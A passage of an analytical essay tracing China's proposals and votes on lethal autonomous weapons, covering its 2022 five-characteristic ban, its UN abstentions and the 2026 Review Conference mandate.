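Both texts refer to international law and ethics. Under the mandate, international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group, but states had already opened the 2019 guiding principles with almost the same sentence. The phrase "normative and operational framework" also dates from 2019. The reference to existing protocols is closer to China's 2016 request for a new protocol than to the 2021 paper. Many other states also wanted a new protocol.

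China may have borrowed the paper's "tiered and categorized regulation" from the expert group, where a similar two-tier approach was gaining support during 2021. But the resemblance is loose, because only the group's approach included prohibitions.

Main Committee II also drafted the final declaration's passage on autonomous weapons. A phrase found only in China's paper would be evidence that the paper influenced this passage, as would a delegation crediting China with a change to the text. General language about humanitarian law or human responsibility would not be, because the 2019 principles already contained it.

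The timing also makes it unlikely that the paper had much influence. The committee had a draft report by 14 December, the day after Li spoke, and the final mandate came in large part from private negotiations over a question the paper did not cover. China might have contributed most by pressing for the words "human control", which most of the expert group wanted. But Canada, Israel and the United States had opposed those words in the group earlier that year, and China would have needed to persuade all three.

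## What China has proposed and how it has voted since

Within eight months of the Review Conference, China wrote a paper for the expert group that was almost entirely about autonomous weapons, which its position paper had not named. The *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) refers back to the 2021 paper, invites further discussion of it, and is more specific about what human control requires.

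### A ban on weapons with five characteristics

China proposes sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable system:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
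- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2018 China defined all lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics, a definition that excluded any weapon with an off switch. Under the 2022 scheme such a weapon counts as autonomous, and China accepts that states should regulate it.

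China's proposed ban remained narrow, with China suggesting that states follow the example of the blinding-laser protocol and work towards a legal instrument against weapons with "all of the five characteristics". In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, objects that this leaves out many weapons whose use could still break the law of war, for instance because they cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters in a crowded area.

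He is right about the ban, because a manufacturer could escape it by adding an off switch or by freezing the software before delivery so that the weapon no longer learns. China also says the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each one that states add narrows the ban.

China favours a narrow ban because it says a general one could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It describes a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that a weapon with autonomy at some of these links will not necessarily have indiscriminate effects. This is a fair point about a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, because the crew may have only seconds to react and there are usually few civilians nearby. But it doesn't justify requiring a weapon to have all five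 characteristics before states ban it. A ban on any weapon that nobody can stop would still allow the gun, provided that the crew could switch it off.

China also applies the concept of a killing chain inconsistently. It says autonomy outside the chain raises no humanitarian concern and gives reconnaissance drones as an example, yet it counts observation as a link in the chain. A drone's software could misidentify a target during reconnaissance and lead an officer to order a mistaken strike.

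### Weapons that fall in neither class

China says an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. This means that people can use it securely and reliably and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. This test is stricter than what China proposed in the 2021 paper, where it asked states only to try to keep weapons stoppable. Mako understates the requirement when he writes that a weapon outside the ban needs only "appropriate" human involvement.

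Many weapons would be neither banned nor classed as acceptable. Suppose an army launches a drone with no radio link, which circles over an area and attacks only radars, using software that does not learn. The drone has a lethal payload, no human controls it after launch and nobody can call it back, but it does not kill indiscriminately or evolve. It therefore has only three of the five characteristics and escapes the ban. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

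China does not say what states should do with such a drone. A government that wanted strict rules could argue that anything not acceptable is forbidden, while a defence ministry that owned the drones would cite the words "all of the five" to justify keeping them.

For the acceptable weapons, China repeats its call for "tiered and categorized regulation" and for self-restraint in research, but says countries should decide on specific measures "based on their own national situation". They could exchange information through case studies and workshops. China's 2016 objection to national weapon reviews also applies here, since two countries could put the same weapon in different tiers.

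### What China kept in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 China sent the UN its views on military AI, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The submission refers to the 2021 paper and repeats its main phrases, including absolute military advantage, human control and "AI for good". It adds a slogan, a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI", under which humans always bear final responsibility and military AI should respect human dignity and human rights.

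The submission says that relevant weapons must be under human control but, unlike the earlier texts, does not mention being able to suspend them. It also leaves out the 2021 complaint about ideological lines and man-made barriers in technology, asking only that efforts against proliferation not hinder innovation and peaceful uses. China may have avoided attacking American export controls because the submission was meant to attract wide support.

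Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, spoke at UN talks on military AI on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), a short summary of the speech, he called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said all relevant weapons should remain under human control "at all times". That could mean someone must be able to intervene at every moment, which would exclude the anti-radar drone. It could also mean only that some commander is always responsible for it. The summary doesn't mention absolute military advantage, but it is too brief for the omission to show that China had dropped the idea.

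### Two abstentions at the General Assembly

On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to Mako. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

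The resolution was mild. It called on the parties to the weapons convention to finish the "elements" of an instrument that the expert group was already drafting, "with a view to future negotiation". The campaigners complained that it did not demand immediate negotiations.

The most likely reason for China's abstention is that it wanted states to agree on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules would cover before negotiating a legally binding instrument. China took this position in *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published eight days before the vote, and said it supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature".

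The resolution did not clearly conflict with this condition, because it set no date for negotiations and called for the elements to be finished first. China may have objected to other parts of the text. It noted the UN Secretary-General's calls to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and it encouraged further exchanges among states without specifying a forum, whereas China regards the convention as the most appropriate one. These possible reasons are inferred from China's general position, so they are less certain than its vote.

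Later that month, China set out its views for the convention's parties in its *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November. It supported the expert group in "continuing its discussions" and hoped for substantive progress as soon as possible, but did not mention a binding instrument.

A better test of the condition came on 4 September 2026, when the expert group adopted a report by consensus. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told governments the following week that the report included a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the characterisation covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, with potentially lethal results. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment.

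China joined the consensus on that report, although the characterisation is much wider than China's own list. A weapon can fall within it without being unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve. States had therefore met half of China's condition without adopting its narrow definition.

On 29 October the First Committee voted on a stronger resolution, which called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained again, according to 日本時事新聞.

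States had not agreed on what the rules would cover, so China could still say that conditions were not mature. The Red Cross pointed out before the Review Conference that the expert group had settled no specific prohibitions or restrictions. But governments normally settle a treaty's scope by negotiating it, and requiring agreement beforehand risks the same delay as China's 2016 demand for definitions first. China may want a treaty eventually, but its abstention on the call to begin negotiations is hard to count as support.

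### The summits on responsible military AI

China has also become less willing to endorse declarations made outside the UN. It supported the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in 2023. It did not endorse the blueprint from the Seoul summit in 2024 or the declaration from the A Coruña summit in February 2026. The United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration.

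None of these texts was legally binding, so fear of new legal duties can't explain the change. China's preference for rules made through the UN, with every country taking part, may explain some of it, but the 2023 summit was no more universal than the later ones. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion article from a Canadian research institute, accuses both powers of abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. The accusation goes too far in China's case, since China kept taking part in the expert group and joined its consensus in September 2026.

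### The Seventh Review Conference

At the meeting where in den Bosch presented the report, governments also discussed what the Review Conference should do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would not settle the open questions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

China's delegate spoke briefly. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work". He asked for neither a treaty nor more discussion. In practice this favoured the cautious side, because Russia would also have to accept the mandate.

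Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of meetings a year. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted the draft within one year. The United States proposed a five-year mandate to write a non-binding document, which it said governments could apply immediately and revise as technology changed.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert and wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer required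 the rules to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

This account does not mention China, so China was probably not the main obstacle, but that does not show that it would have accepted "negotiate". Its abstention three weeks earlier, on a resolution with the same word, suggests reluctance. However, it has supported a binding instrument in principle for most of the past decade and had no need to object while Russia was doing so. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said at the start of the conference that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she named the United States, Israel and Russia among them.

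The final mandate still goes further than the 2021 mandate, which referred only to "possible measures". The expert group must now draft an instrument, meeting ten days a year, and report in 2028. In its report, the group must recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It works by consensus, so China, like any other party, can block that recommendation.

The conference also endorsed the elements in the expert group's report, which deal with human control in more detail than any of China's texts. According to 日本時事新聞, they call for a responsible human chain of command and for suitable limits on the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers. They also call on states to make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.

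"Where feasible" is close to the "efforts" that China asked for in 2021 and weaker than its 2022 test, under which a weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time. The elements are clearer about the anti-radar drone. Its crew would have to limit where and how long it could search for targets, but a government with no practical way to recall it could still argue that it had done enough.

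### Self-restraint in practice

China called for self-restraint in military AI research in both 2021 and 2022, but outsiders have little way to check whether it has shown any. Mako writes that Beijing is developing many of the autonomous capabilities that its proposed ban would leave out. He names no particular weapon, so his claim is evidence only of a general direction. It doesn't show that China broke a promise, because China never promised to give up those weapons.

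Mako's point about secrecy is stronger. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges it to review the legality of new weapons, yet it discloses very little about how it does so. He adds that other major powers are similarly secretive. If China has dropped a weapon on principle, its rivals cannot know that and so have no reason to drop theirs.

At Tsinghua University in Beijing in the summer of 2026, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a more concrete form of restraint, a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that he thought a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now and hoped China and the United States would take up the moratorium between them. Zhou Bo, a retired senior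 colonel in the Chinese military, said at the same event that the two countries should lead the rule-making. Zhou does not speak for the government, whose official texts ask for rules agreed by all. But the two governments could agree on a threshold without waiting for other countries to join a convention, and engineers would then know which research had to stop.
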